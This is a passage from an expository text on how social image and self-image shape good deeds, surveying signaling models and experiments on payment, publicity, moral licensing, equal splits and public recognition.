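A very small reward raises contributions slightly, a medium one lowers them considerably, and a large one finally makes up for the loss of image it causes. But nearly all of the contribution came from image to begin with. With the other numbers unchanged, raising the reward would always raise contributions if μ were below about 23. The model therefore gives reason to expect payment to backfire only where esteem was the main motive for contributing.

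Small rewards are more likely to reduce contributions if people also want to avoid looking greedy. A good deed can suggest greed only if it brings a profit. If people differ much more in their taste for money than in their altruism, observers learn mostly about greed, and contributions may drop sharply as soon as there is any profit. Bénabou and Tirole add that outside the laboratory, a deed becomes profitable only when the payment exceeds the value of the person's time. Someone who gives up an hour worth $40 makes no profit from a $10 fee. Experiments that offer small sums to people who have already turned up may therefore miss the amounts at which the effect is strongest.

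Bénabou and Tirole cite an experiment by Mellström and Johannesson on 238 people's willingness to join a blood donor program. Some could join without payment, some would receive about $7 for joining, and some could either keep the $7 or give it to a cancer charity.

| | No payment | Payment | Payment they could give to charity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women who joined | 52% | 30% | 53% |
| Men who joined | 28% | 37% | 33% |

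The changes among men could easily be due to chance, but the drop among women is large. Bénabou and Tirole suggest that women care more than men about seeming compassionate, to others and to themselves. This stronger concern for image (a higher μ) would explain why more women than men joined without payment, why fewer women joined when they were paid, and why more joined again when they could give the payment away. Greater average altruism among women would explain only the higher rate without payment. However, nobody measured how much the participants cared about their image, and each percentage is based on only about 40 people.

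A 1973 finding by Upton fits the example of the town. Paying for blood attracted new donors but reduced donations from people who had regularly given for free.

### Publicity as a source of doubt

People also differ in how much they crave esteem. Suppose that in the same town, without any reward, 70 percent of people have an image weight of 0.5, as before, and 30 percent have a weight of 1, and that these weights are unrelated to altruism. Only the altruists give, because even a selfish person with a weight of 1 would gain only 3 from giving, less than the cost of 4.2.

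The town then starts publishing the names of givers, which doubles everyone's image weight. Selfish people who crave esteem would now gain 6 from giving if it still proved that a person was an altruist, so they begin to give. They raise the share of givers to 65 percent of the town and lower the givers' average altruism from 3 to about 2.3. For a typical altruist, the image value of giving rises from 1.5 to 2.3. It would have reached 3 if observers had still treated every giver as an altruist.

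In the general version of Bénabou and Tirole's model, this suspicion weakens the effect of publicity but does not reverse it, at least for people who mainly want to seem altruistic. When visibility is high, the average effect on contributions grows with the cube root of visibility, so making deeds eight times as visible only doubles the effect. Publicity can discourage people who mainly worry about looking greedy from doing a paid deed, because others also learn about the payment.

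Boasting often fails for the same reason. Choosing to publicize a gift is evidence of a craving for esteem. Bénabou and Tirole show that people who care about their image may therefore keep quiet about a good deed and hope that others hear of it some other way. If observers learn of an anonymous gift, they can largely rule out a wish for applause. This helps explain why people admire such gifts most and why they are rare, since donors who want esteem usually lose the chance of it by giving anonymously.

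Turning down a payment can look suspicious too. Bénabou and Tirole describe an extreme case in which some people do not care about their image at all and the others care about almost nothing else. The first group would never refuse money they had earned, so anyone who publicly refused it would reveal that they cared about their image, and as a result nobody refuses. The women in the blood donor experiment evidently did not face such an extreme problem, because the option to give the money away made a large difference to them.

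Observers do seem suspicious of public generosity. Kraft-Todd, Kleiman-Weiner and Young (2023), in *Virtue Discounting*, ran 14 online studies with 9,360 participants. In most of them, participants read about a woman who had done several good deeds, such as giving blood or volunteering at an animal shelter, and rated her generosity from 0 to 100. Across the studies, her average rating was 84.2 when she acted in private and 71.3 when she acted in public. The gap was smaller for fairness, as when she cut some food in two and let the other person choose a piece, with averages of 80.1 in private and 73.0 in public.

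In two of the studies, some participants read a version that did not mention whether anyone knew. They rated the woman's generosity about the same as when she acted in private, and about 6 points higher than when she acted in public. People therefore seem to mark down public generosity rather than give extra credit for secrecy. Participants also thought the public giver acted less from principle, which seems to explain much of the difference. Some descriptions in the other studies stated the woman's motive, which could produce a gap by itself, but the descriptions in these two studies did not.

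Participants still thought the public giver was quite generous. She also has an advantage that the ratings leave out, because in real life a private giver earns the higher rating only from people who find out about the gift. Law, Wylie and colleagues (2025) note that public good deeds can inspire others to act well, even though observers often doubt the motives behind them.

People may also misjudge how others will see them. In one study reported in *People are more skeptical of others' public virtue motivations than their own*, participants discounted other people's public good deeds but expected observers to see their own as more principled. In Bénabou and Tirole's model, everyone correctly anticipates what observers will think. If people are too optimistic, they will boast more often than the model implies.

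### Paying people in public and in private

If payment discourages people by spoiling their image, payment should work less well when others are watching. Ariely, Bracha and Meier (2009) tested this by asking 161 Princeton undergraduates to press the X and Z keys in turn for up to five minutes. Each pair of presses raised 1 cent for a charity at first, and the rate fell in steps to a hundredth of a cent. The first 600 pairs raised $3.50 in total.

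The researchers randomly varied three things. Some students worked in private, while others knew they would have to tell everyone in the room which charity they had worked for, how much they had raised, and how much, if anything, they had earned for themselves. Some could earn as much for themselves as they raised for the charity, and others earned nothing. The charity was either the American Red Cross, which 92 percent of surveyed students viewed favorably, or the National Rifle Association (NRA), which 72 percent viewed unfavorably.

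| Average pairs of key presses | Private, unpaid | Private, paid | Public, unpaid | Public, paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charity the student thought others liked | 548 | 740 | 822 | 702 |
| Red Cross | 517 | 737 | 900 | 814 |

Without pay, students worked much harder in public than in private. Pay raised their effort in private. In public, average effort fell with pay, but the drop was not statistically significant. The difference between the effects of pay in the two settings was significant, so the experiment is good evidence that being watched made pay less effective. It does not show that pay reduced total effort.

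Another 26 students who were paid well to press as fast as they could averaged 1,290 pairs, so the students who pressed in public had not simply reached their physical limit.

Results for the disliked charity are harder to interpret. Unpaid students did little for it in either setting, even though working for it in public should have embarrassed them. Ariely and colleagues suggest that students may have felt obliged to do some minimum amount. Among students who thought others disliked their charity, pay raised private effort from 204 to 559 pairs but again had no significant effect in public. The work carried little honor for pay to spoil, and if anything, the money should have given students an excuse for doing it. A wish not to look greedy, the λ in the model, explains this result better than a wish to look altruistic. But the evidence is weaker, because the difference between pay's effects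 in public and in private was only marginally significant, and was not significant for the NRA alone.

The researchers found a similar pattern among 151 people on exercise bikes at a Massachusetts Institute of Technology gym, where each mile raised $1 for a charity. Paid riders went about 0.56 miles farther than unpaid riders in a private room, and no farther in the main gym. But the researchers offered pay only in the last weeks of the campaign, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

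### A reward that raised visible effort

A larger field experiment, reported in *Social Image, Observer Identity, and Crowding Up* (Asulin, Heller and colleagues, 2024), seems at first to point the other way. It involved a regional council in southern Israel and 670 secondary school students aged 13 to 18. Each student walked for up to an hour with a phone app that counted steps, and the council pledged a tenth of a shekel per step toward a new sports center.

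The app kept some students' results confidential and sent others' results to a friend they had named or to a randomly chosen schoolmate. Some of the older students also received a personal reward. Every 500 steps, up to 3,000, earned them half an hour toward the volunteering hours that Israeli high school students must complete. The friends and schoolmates who received these students' results also learned about the reward.

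Without a reward, observed students averaged 3,591 steps and unobserved students 3,013. The researchers measured the reward's effect only among students in the tenth grade and above, because younger students were not eligible for it.

| Share who walked more than 3,000 steps | No reward | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Unobserved | 51.4% | 47.8% |
| Observed | 65.2% | 87.2% |

The reward made no clear difference in private, but in public it led many more students to walk past 3,000 steps, where it stopped. Asulin and colleagues call this "crowding up". They argue that the reward casts doubt on the motives of anyone who walks up to 3,000 steps. A student who keeps going gets nothing more, and so can show that the volunteering credit was not their motive.

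This can happen even if the reward is too small to affect what anyone does in private. In a numerical example from the paper, when an acquaintance is watching, such a reward increases the share of moderately generous people who go past the threshold from 33 percent to 50 percent. The reward adds to the esteem that selfish people hope to get, so a few more of them do the rewarded amount, and the moderately generous do more to distinguish themselves from them.

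Some of the effect could have a simpler cause. The app showed students how far they were from the next reward level, and those who knew that others would see their result may have treated 3,000 steps as a target and walked slightly past it on the way home. To check for this, the researchers raised the threshold to 3,300 steps. The reward still had a significant effect only among observed students, though a smaller one.

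The researchers also expected that an acquaintance might matter more than a friend, because a friend already knows what a person is like. In the full sample, the difference was too small to rule out chance. Younger students responded more to an acquaintance and older ones more to a friend, but the researchers had not predicted this difference. The published version, *Social image, observer identity, and crowding up* (2025), describes the findings as partly exploratory.

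### Why the two experiments may agree

Ariely and colleagues paid Princeton students for every pair of key presses, at a falling rate but with no upper limit, so any extra effort might have been for the extra money. Rewarded effort may have become a weaker signal in both experiments, but only the Israeli students could make an extra effort that was clearly unrewarded, because their reward stopped at 3,000 steps.

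The experiments also measured different outcomes. Ariely and colleagues reported average effort, while the main result of the Israeli experiment is the share of students above a threshold. A reward could raise that share even if it made the first 3,000 steps less impressive.

The kind of reward may matter too. People suspect greed more readily when the reward is cash than when it is credit for volunteering. All the older students needed such credit, so observers could infer little about any one of them from wanting it. In Bénabou and Tirole's formula, a reward that people value about equally (a low *s*) weakens the signal less. They suggest that this is one reason charities thank donors with mugs and umbrellas, which most people value about the same.

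An online experiment that combined cash with a cap helps to separate these explanations. Birke (2019) registered it in *Anti-Bunching*, as a study of how people respond to a bonus for reaching a set amount of charitable work, and reported the results in a dissertation, *Essays in Behavioral Economics*. Participants could transcribe up to 38 pieces of text, each of which earned 8 cents for charity. Some were also offered 40 cents for themselves if they completed at least 15. In half the cases, another participant would see a badge showing the worker's photograph, work, donation and bonus, and judge the worker's generosity.

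| | Private, no bonus | Private, bonus | Visible, no bonus | Visible, bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completed 15 or more | 19.8% | 51.7% | 22.1% | 54.9% |
| Completed 17 or more | 18.3% | 22.2% | 21.0% | 30.4% |

The bonus raised the share who completed at least 17 tasks by 3.9 percentage points in private and 9.4 points when others could see. Cash can also push people past a threshold, then, which favors the cap over the kind of reward as an explanation. But most of those who responded to the bonus did not do even two tasks more than it required, although they knew that someone would judge their generosity. Birke estimates that at least a quarter of them cared enough about sending a signal to do the two extra tasks. The bonus also increased the number of people who reached 15 tasks by about as much in public as in private, so there is no sign here that being watched made people reluctant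 to take the money. The doubt that a small one-off bonus casts on a good deed may matter a lot to some people but very little to most.

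## What visibility distorts: which deeds people choose and where

People usually do more of a good deed when others can see it. The experiments found this for voting in Michigan and vaccination in Sierra Leone, but each measured only one kind of deed. Someone who wants to look good can also neglect deeds that few people see, or give exactly what convention treats as fair. If many people do this, their public behavior becomes a poor guide to what they value, and the esteem some people gain may be esteem that others lose.

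### Good in public, selfish in private

Hong and colleagues extend the cutoff model to people who have many dealings, some public and some private. Suppose a manager's dealings at work are public and those at home are private. Colleagues know only how the manager behaves at work, while relatives know how the manager behaves both at work and at home. Each dealing is a chance to do a good deed, the cost is the same every time, and the manager cares equally about each person's opinion. Suppose also, for simplicity, that the manager treats all colleagues alike and all relatives alike.

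A good record at work impresses relatives as well as colleagues. If the manager has few colleagues, a few good deeds are enough to earn esteem from both groups. Hong and colleagues call this cheap signaling, and it makes people behave better in public than they would if all their dealings were of one kind. But relatives who know about the good record also know that the manager is not among the most selfish people. Being selfish at home then loses the manager less esteem, so more people are selfish there, an effect known as moral licensing.

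The example with uniformly distributed altruism can show how large the two effects are. Let *t* be the share of dealings that are public. People with altruism above *p* do good deeds in public, and people above a higher level, *q*, also do them in private. Those who do good in both places have an average altruism of (1 + *q*)/2. Those who do good only in public average (*p* + *q*)/2, and those who never do average *p*/2. A good deed at home therefore raises relatives' estimate by (1 − *p*)/2, instead of the usual one half, and the private cutoff is

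*q* = *c* − μ(1 − *p*)/2.

A good deed at work raises colleagues' estimate by one half. For someone who is selfish at home, it also raises relatives' estimate, by *q*/2. There are (1 − *t*)/*t* relatives for every colleague, so the public cutoff is

*p* = *c* − (μ/2)(1 + *q*(1 − *t*)/*t*),

or zero if this is negative. The table gives the results when the cost and the image concern are both 0.8.

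| Share of dealings that are public | People who do good in public | People who do good in private | Good deeds as a share of all dealings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | | 60% | 60% |
| 20% | 100% | 60% | 68% |
| 50% | 79% | 52% | 66% |
| 80% | 65% | 46% | 62% |
| 100% | 60% | | 60% |

Hong and colleagues draw six predictions from the model, and the table illustrates all of them:

1. When people have both kinds of dealings, they behave better in public than they would if all their dealings were of one kind.
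2. They do so less as the public share grows.
3. In private, they behave no better than they would if all their dealings were of one kind, and usually worse.
4. Private behavior gets worse as the public share grows.
5. People behave better in public than in private.
6. Making more dealings public can reduce the total number of good deeds.

When half of all dealings are public, people whose altruism is between about 0.21 and 0.48 help their colleagues but not their relatives, although they care equally about both.

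The most surprising prediction is that the total falls, even though people are more likely to do a good deed in a dealing once it is public. The manager now has more colleagues to treat well, so a good public record takes more effort, and fewer people keep one. Those who still keep one stand out more from the most selfish people, which gives them more license to be selfish at home. Cameras, online ratings and social media all make more dealings public, so the model is a reason to doubt that they will make people kinder overall.

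These results assume that observers do not mind inconsistency. If relatives also dislike hypocrisy, fewer people behave well only in public, and if they dislike it enough, nobody does. Licensing is also weaker if relatives mainly want to know whether the manager cares about them specifically, because kindness to colleagues is then poor evidence of that.

In this model, one good deed can either replace or encourage another, depending on where good deeds become more costly. If they become more costly at home, people do fewer there and more at work. If they become more costly at work, people do fewer in both places, because a good record at work is then more impressive and gives those who have one a stronger license to do less at home.

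### Testing the model with lunches for street cleaners

Hong and colleagues tested the predictions on 179 students at Wuhan University in 2022. Each student started with 100 yuan and, for each of five low-income sanitation workers, could give 20 yuan (about $2.70) to provide a 30-yuan lunch. There were five observers. If two of the lunches were public, for example, all five observers saw the student's decisions about those two, and three of the observers also saw the decisions about the other three.

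Every student decided what to do for each possible number of public lunches, from none to five. The researchers then picked one of these six cases at random, carried out the student's decisions and had the observers rate the student's generosity from 0 to 5. Students received either 3 or 5 yuan for each point, so a perfect rating from everyone earned a student 75 or 125 yuan. The observers earned a fixed amount.

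Each student made ten yes-or-no decisions, which allows 1,024 patterns. Only ten of these fit the model, yet 134 students (75 percent) chose one of them. Of these students, 51 always gave or never gave, which is weaker evidence for the model because many other theories would also allow it. The other 83 switched between giving and keeping at points the model allows.

Students gave about equally often when all the lunches were private (59 percent) and when all were public (57 percent). When some lunches were public and others private, students gave more often at the public ones, and giving at both kinds declined as the number of public lunches rose. Total giving showed no upward trend.

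Total giving only partly fits the uniform example, which predicts more good deeds whenever some but not all are public than when none or all are. With the lower payment for esteem, students did give more in total when one lunch was public than when none or all were. With the higher payment, they gave less when two were public than when none or all were. Other distributions of altruism allow such a dip, but the model always predicts a rise when the public share is very small. Hong and colleagues point out that five lunches may be too few to show this rise.

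The researchers paid participants for esteem so that each observer's opinion would be worth the same amount. The experiment is therefore good evidence that people understand how an audience's knowledge changes the value of a good deed, but not that they respond the same way to unpaid esteem from colleagues and relatives.

### Does a good deed license a bad one?

Psychologists had studied moral licensing for two decades before this, mostly as a matter of self-image. In a typical experiment, participants do or recall something good and then face an unexpected second choice. Because they cannot plan for it, signaling through easy deeds plays no role. The model predicts licensing unless the second deed is much easier than the first. In that case, people who failed to do the first may do the second to repair their image, which psychologists call moral cleansing.

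In an early study, Sachdeva, Iliev and Medin (2009) found that people who wrote about their own good traits then gave less to charity. *A Meta-Analytic Review of Moral Licensing* combined 91 studies with 7,397 participants and estimated a modest effect of 0.31 standard deviations.

Later work made this doubtful. *Three Attempts to Replicate the Moral Licensing Effect* repeated the experiment by Sachdeva and colleagues three times, with 105, 150 and 940 participants, and never found the effect. Published studies also report larger effects than unpublished ones. Kuper and Bott corrected for this in *Has the evidence for moral licensing been inflated by publication bias?*, and the estimate fell to 0.18 with one method and to about zero with another. *Consistency Versus Licensing Effects of Past Moral Behavior* adds that many experiments had no neutral comparison group. If people who recalled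 a good deed behave worse than people who recalled a bad one, the cause could just as well be cleansing.

Moral licensing may depend on whether anyone is watching. Rotella and colleagues (2025), in *Observation Moderates the Moral Licensing Effect*, analyzed 115 experiments with 21,770 participants. For most of the results, they could tell how visible participants' choices were to others.

| Could others see the choices? | Results | Participants | Effect (standard deviations) | After correcting for publication bias |
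|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | 70 | 15,313 | 0.13 | About 0 |
| Partly, or unclear | 38 | 3,138 | 0.27 | About 0 |
| Yes | 11 | 546 | 0.65 | 0.51 |

If people license themselves by improving their self-image, licensing should also occur when they are alone. The evidence for that is weak, although a small effect in some situations remains possible. Licensing in front of an audience has better support, as the model of public and private dealings would suggest. But that evidence comes from only 546 people, and the plausible range for the corrected estimate runs from zero to 0.79. The experiments also weren't randomly assigned to be observed or unobserved, so the observed ones may differ in other ways.

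Hong and colleagues describe an experiment by Exley (2018) that is more direct because it varied what observers knew. Donors gave less when observers learned about their earlier gifts. Hong and colleagues also cite data from the International Committee of the Red Cross, in which donors responded more to a campaign's first request and were then less likely to respond to requests from other campaigns. Licensing could explain this, but so could having less money left to give.

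### Why so many people give exactly half

Visibility can also push people toward a particular amount. In the dictator game, one player decides how to divide a sum of money and the other has to accept. Typically 20 to 30 percent of people give exactly half. Very few give more than that, and often only a few give slightly less. Business partners and friends at restaurants also tend to split things equally.

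A taste for fairness alone does not explain this. Suppose someone is dividing $20, and giving *d* dollars less than half feels as bad as losing *d*²/2 dollars. That person does best by giving $9, because giving a tenth dollar would only remove a feeling as bad as losing 50 cents. Someone who feels unfairness ten times as strongly gives $9.90. However much people care about fairness, they gain by keeping a little more than half.

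In *Social Image and the 50–50 Norm*, Andreoni and Bernheim (2009) model people who care about fairness and also want others to think they are fair. A person's type is how much they care about fairness. People who care more give more, partly to distinguish themselves from those who care less. They can't distinguish themselves by giving more than half, because giving away 60 percent is also unfair, and the most fair-minded people dislike it most. As a result, the most fair-minded people all give exactly half.

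The wish to look fair also explains why few people give just under half. Someone who gave 48 percent would save little money but would no longer look fair-minded. If people instead wanted to look altruistic, those who cared most about their image would give more than half. Andreoni and Bernheim show that the group giving exactly half grows as image matters more. This fits earlier experiments, in which fewer people split equally when even the experimenter could not tell who had given what.

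Less obviously, the model predicts that people will give differently when chance sometimes decides the division. If chance might have given the recipient only $1, observers can't tell whether a person who gave $1 chose to do so. More people should then choose this otherwise arbitrary amount, and fewer should choose half.

Andreoni and Bernheim tested this with 59 pairs of students at the University of Wisconsin–Madison. One student in each pair chose how to divide $20 with the other, but chance could decide instead. At the end, everyone in the room learned who had received what, but not whether the student or chance had decided. For 29 of the pairs, the recipient got either $1 or $19 whenever chance decided. The students chose what to give in four versions of the game, in which the probability that chance would decide ranged from zero to three quarters.

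| What these students gave | Chance never decides | Chance decides three times in four |
|---|---|---|
| Half ($10) | 69% | 34% |
| $1 | 3% | 48% |
| Nothing | 17% | 10% |

In the other 30 pairs, chance gave the recipient either nothing or everything. As chance became more likely to decide, more students gave nothing, fewer gave half, and no one gave $1. Students evidently wanted to give $1 only when it could pass for bad luck. The samples are small, but it is hard to think of another motive for picking exactly the amount that chance might have picked. The result also suggests that about half of the students who split equally when their choice was visible would not have done so if they had a good enough excuse.

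The conventional amount need not be half. Andreoni and Bernheim note that people seem to apply a different standard when they have earned the money. The model predicts that if everyone agreed the fair share was 40 percent, people would cluster at that amount instead.

### How the question changes the answer

Researchers usually measure generosity by offering people a choice, and the choice itself can affect how much people do for their image. One method is to offer a single choice, such as between taking €100 and having a donation made to charity. Another is to list several amounts of money and ask, for each one, whether the person would take it or have the donation made. The researchers then draw one amount at random and carry out the person's choice for it. Without image concerns, the same share of people should be willing to give up €100 under both methods.

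Bénabou, Falk and colleagues (2024) predict in *Eliciting Moral Preferences under Image Concerns* that the single offer produces more giving than the list when image matters a little, but less when image matters a lot. To see why, suppose Alice truly values the donation at €120 and Bob at €40. The list contains every price from zero to €200, all equally likely.

To look like Alice on the list, Bob has to turn down every price up to €120, which costs him €16 on average. When the only offer is €50, he just has to turn that down, at a cost of €10. If looking like Alice is worth €12 to Bob, he may pretend with the single offer, but he will answer the list honestly. Because the list requires more detailed answers, a weak concern for image is not enough to make pretending worthwhile.

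Suppose that looking like Alice is worth €80 to Bob, and the single offer is €150. Turning it down would cost him €110, so he takes the money. On the list, he could turn down every price up to €200 at an average cost of €64, because the price that counts will probably be much lower. People like Alice have the same reason to exaggerate, and some people like Bob will imitate them. Both may look as if they wouldn't give up the donation at any price, even though they are still weighing costs and benefits.

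Bénabou and colleagues tested this by asking about 700 participants to choose between €100 and a €350 donation to a charity in India, enough to treat five tuberculosis patients and save one life on average. Some participants chose in complete anonymity, while others knew that people would observe and judge their choice. The table gives the share who chose the donation.

| | Single offer | Price list |
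|---|---|---|
| Anonymous | 59% | 48% |
| Observed | 63% | 72% |

The order reversed as predicted. But gaps this large would arise by chance about 6 or 7 percent of the time, so the result needs repeating. Another 366 participants made similar choices about a university voucher, which should not affect anyone's image, and the two methods gave about the same answer.

If the result holds up, it matters for much of the evidence on image. Observation raised giving by only 4 percentage points with the single offer, but by 24 with the list. A researcher who used just one method could therefore conclude that people care very little or a great deal about being watched, depending on the method. Even the anonymous answers may not reveal true preferences, because participants still knew what they had chosen and may have cared about their self-image.

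### What policymakers can learn from public behavior

A government has a similar problem if it judges how much people value clean streets or blood donation by what they do in public, since they may be acting for the sake of their image.

Suppose a government wants to estimate the average altruism in a population. It knows only that altruism is spread evenly over a range of width one, that a good deed costs 0.8, and that 60 percent of people do it. If nobody can see what others do, average altruism must be 0.9. If everyone can see, the estimate depends on how much people care about image. It is 0.9 if their image concern is zero and 0.5 if it is 0.8. With an even chance of being seen, the same range of image concern gives estimates between 0.7 and 0.9.

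Ali and Bénabou analyze this trade-off in *Image Versus Information* (2020). Publicity is an inexpensive way to get people to contribute to a public good, but it makes it harder for the government to learn how much people value that good, which it needs to know to set spending and laws. Some privacy is therefore worth having even if people contribute less. The government can't simply subtract the effect of image concerns, because it is unsure how strong they are. Ali and Bénabou conclude that privacy should generally be greater in societies where values and image concerns change quickly, because old information is less useful there.

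This argument is theoretical, and a government could also learn about values from secret ballots or anonymous surveys. But people do misread each other's values in practice. Bénabou and Tirole cite a study by Prentice and Miller in which students overestimated how much their peers approved of drinking. In a later study by Prentice and Schroeder, students who learned what their peers had said anonymously reported drinking less. Public behavior had hidden what many students thought, as it had with the Saudi men who underestimated support for women working.

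### Does one person's esteem cost another's?

Visibility shifts esteem from some people to others without adding to the total. On moving day, concern for image brought more helpers but did not raise the neighbors' average opinion of one another. The same is true in the uniform example. With an image concern of 0.4, 40 percent of people do the good deed. Observers estimate their altruism at 0.8 and everyone else's at 0.3, so the average estimate is 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.5, the same as the population's average altruism.

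If each unit of esteem is worth the same to everyone, the gains and losses in esteem cancel out, but people still put effort into earning it. Raising the image concern from zero to 0.8 leads another 40 percent of the population to do the deed. For these people, the effort exceeds the satisfaction they get from the deed by 0.2 on average, so visibility makes the population worse off unless each extra deed is worth more than 0.2 to others. For the last people to join, the gap is 0.4, so making the deed still more visible helps only if each further deed is worth more than 0.4 to others.

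Bénabou and Tirole conclude that a government should subsidize good deeds by less than their full benefit to others. They call the difference a "reputation tax" because it corrects for the esteem each person gains at others' expense. In most populations, the subsidy should be smallest for deeds that almost everyone or almost no one does, since social pressure is already strong for those deeds.

But esteem may not be worth the same to everyone. In the example with an image concern of 0.4, the 40% of people who do the deed rise 0.3 above the average estimate, and the 60% who don't fall 0.2 below it. If a fall hurts twice as much as an equal rise pleases, the total is 0.4 × 0.3 − 0.6 × 0.4 = −0.12, so visibility does harm even before counting effort. Economists call such a payoff concave, meaning that each further step up in esteem adds less than the one before. The total also depends on the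 standard people judge themselves against. If losses and gains count equally but people feel proud whenever others estimate their altruism at more than 0.4, rather than more than the average of 0.5, the total is +0.1.

Butera, Metcalfe and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring the Welfare Effects of Shame and Pride*, estimated these payoffs in money. In their main experiment, members of a YMCA gym in North Carolina joined a one-month program in which a donor gave the YMCA $2 for each visit. The researchers randomly chose about half of them for public recognition, in which everyone in the group would receive an email at the end of the month listing the name, visits and donations of each person in it. Recognition raised attendance by about 1.2 visits, or 17 percent.

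Before the month began, members said whether they would want to be on the list if they made no visits, one visit, two visits and so on, and how much of an $8 reward they would give up to have each choice carried out. A small chance that the researchers would act on these answers gave members a reason to be honest. Ninety-three percent were willing to pay for their choice at one or more levels of attendance. On average, members would pay to stay off the list if they came rarely and to be on it if they came often. Each extra visit raised the value of being listed by less than the one before, so the payoff was concave.

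Butera and colleagues also ran a version of the key-pressing task for the Red Cross with three groups: strangers on the online platform Prolific, students at Berkeley, and business students in the same class at Boston University. Here, recognition meant a web page showing people's photographs and the amounts they had raised.

| Group | Effect of recognition on effort | Was the payoff concave? | Standard for feeling proud | Total image payoff |
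|---|---|---|---|---|
| YMCA members | +17% | Yes | Above average | Negative |
| Boston University students | +13% | Unclear | Above average | Negative |
| Berkeley students | +14% | Unclear | Average | About zero |
| Strangers on Prolific | +13% | Yes | Below average | Positive |

Recognition changed behavior by similar amounts in all four groups, but it made some groups happier with their image and others less happy. The size of the change in behavior is therefore a poor guide to whether the benefits of publicity justify the emotional harm. On Prolific, the payoff was concave, but people had such a low standard that most could feel proud. Strangers may judge themselves less harshly than classmates do, though four groups are too few to tell.

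For the YMCA members who took part, the gains and losses were about even. The researchers predict a clear loss if the YMCA extended recognition to all its members, because the volunteers had been attending about twice as often as the average member. This prediction relies on a model of how standards would change. The payments also measure how people expected to feel about the list, rather than how they felt when it arrived.

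Butera and colleagues show that when the payoff is concave and people compare themselves with the average, an organization cannot avoid the shame by publishing only the names of its best performers. Anyone who knows about the list can see who is missing from it, and the people left off lose more than the people on it gain.

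## Self-image: good deeds as signals to oneself

Someone who gives in secret gets no esteem from others but may still think better of themselves for it. It isn't obvious how this works, because a signal has to give its audience new information, and here the sender and the audience are the same person. People who already know how altruistic they are learn nothing from their own good deeds. Those who do a good deed in order to feel like a good person should recognize that motive and discount the deed as evidence of their altruism.

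Yet people seem to act for the sake of good news about themselves. Prelec and Bodner (2003), in *Self-signaling and self-control*, describe a 1984 experiment by Quattrone and Tversky in which participants held a hand in cold water for as long as they could bear it. The researchers then told them that an inborn heart condition, which shortens life, affects how well people tolerate cold after exercise. Half heard that people with a bad heart hold out longer, and the other half heard that they give up sooner. After about a minute of hard exercise, everyone repeated the test. Most participants held out for longer or shorter than before, depending on which they had been told was a sign of a healthy heart.

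The participants' behavior in the water could not affect their hearts. Most were not aware of having tried to influence the result, but a significant minority later admitted it. *Self-deception as self-signalling* (Mijović-Prelec and Prelec, 2010) reports that those who admitted it were pessimistic about their hearts, so trying to influence the result apparently reassured only people who did not notice they were doing it.

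Self-signaling means choosing an action partly because it is good news about oneself. Economists explain it in two main ways. One is that people never fully know their own dispositions, even while acting on them. The other is that they know their motives when they act but later forget them.

### Diagnostic utility

In 1995, Ronit Bodner and Drazen Prelec proposed a model of people who are uncertain about their own dispositions. It separates what an action causes from what it reveals. Outcome utility comes from the consequences of the action. Diagnostic utility is the pleasure or pain of what the action reveals about the person. In the notation used here, a person of type *v* who chooses *a* gets

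*u*(*a*, *v*) + μ(E[*V*(*v*) | *a*] − E[*V*(*v*)]).

*V*(*v*) is how good the person would feel if they learned for certain that their type was *v*. The term in brackets is how much the action raises or lowers the person's expectation of *V*(*v*). If *V*(*v*) is *v*, people choose as they do in the social-image model, except that their own estimate of their altruism replaces the observers' estimate.

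The trait must matter to the person and influence what they do, but they must be unable to discover it by introspection. Prelec and Bodner argue that such a trait can still influence choices because people know it at a gut level, though not consciously. For example, people can't find out how much cold they can stand by imagining their hand in a bucket of cold water, but their tolerance still affects when they pull their hand out of a real one.

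People can learn as much about themselves from a small act as from a large one. Someone who takes a dollar from a collection plate when nobody is looking learns that they are a thief just as surely as if they had taken all the money. This helps explain why people make an effort to do things that achieve little by themselves, such as casting one vote among millions.

People may care about a trait for its own sake or for what it predicts about their behavior. Prelec and Bodner illustrate the difference with two men, Tom and Harry, each tempted by a casual sexual encounter. The temptation is the sum of a permanent appetite for such encounters and the attraction of the moment, each equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. Tom does not want to be a man with a strong appetite, while Harry only wants such encounters to be rare.

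Suppose each man gives in only when the temptation is above 1.8, which happens 2 percent of the time. A single lapse would raise Tom's estimate of his appetite from about 0.5 to 0.93, close to the maximum. It would raise Harry's estimate of the chance that he will give in on a future occasion from 2 percent to only 13 percent. Someone who nearly always behaves well would therefore lose much more from a lapse if they care about their underlying character than if they care only about their future behavior.

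### Taking a good deed at face value

After a good deed, a person can take it at face value or allow for having done it partly to feel good about themselves. To see the difference in the uniform example, suppose that the deed again costs 0.8, but nobody else can see it and people put a weight of 0.4 on their self-image.

People who judge their own conduct naively assume that they would do the deed only if it were worth the cost for its own sake, which requires a *v* above 0.8. They therefore estimate their altruism at 0.9 if they do the deed and 0.4 if they don't. The difference of 0.5 is worth 0.2 to them, so those with a *v* above 0.6 do the deed, and their average *v* is 0.8 rather than the 0.9 they estimate.

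A discounting judge realizes that the cutoff is 0.6 and correctly calculates average altruism as 0.8 above it and 0.3 below it. The difference is again 0.5, so the same people act. With a less even distribution of altruism, the two judges could also behave differently. The table also includes people who do not care about their self-image when they choose.

| Does self-image affect the choice? | How the person judges the deed | Share who act | Self-estimate after acting | Self-estimate after not acting | Average self-estimate |
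|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | At face value | 20% | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Yes | At face value | 40% | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Yes | With a discount | 40% | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| No | With a discount | 20% | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.4 |

Average altruism is 0.5 in every row. People who act for their self-image and then take the deed at face value think too well of themselves. Those in the last row think too badly of themselves, because they suspect a motive they do not have. Prelec and Bodner doubt that this case is realistic, except perhaps in some forms of psychosis.

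They think the naive judge may be close to the truth, because people tend to rate themselves too highly. In one survey, 94 percent of university professors considered themselves better than average at their work. But this is weak evidence for self-signaling in particular because, as Mijović-Prelec and Prelec point out, people may simply give more weight to whatever they are good at.

Good conduct tends to escalate when people discount their own good deeds because they may have done them for self-image. If people can choose how much to do, a moderately generous act soon becomes weak evidence of generosity, because a less generous person would also do it for that reason. A more generous person has to do more to be sure of their own generosity. This can continue until no further improvement is possible, and people may then describe their conduct with rules that contain "always" or "never".

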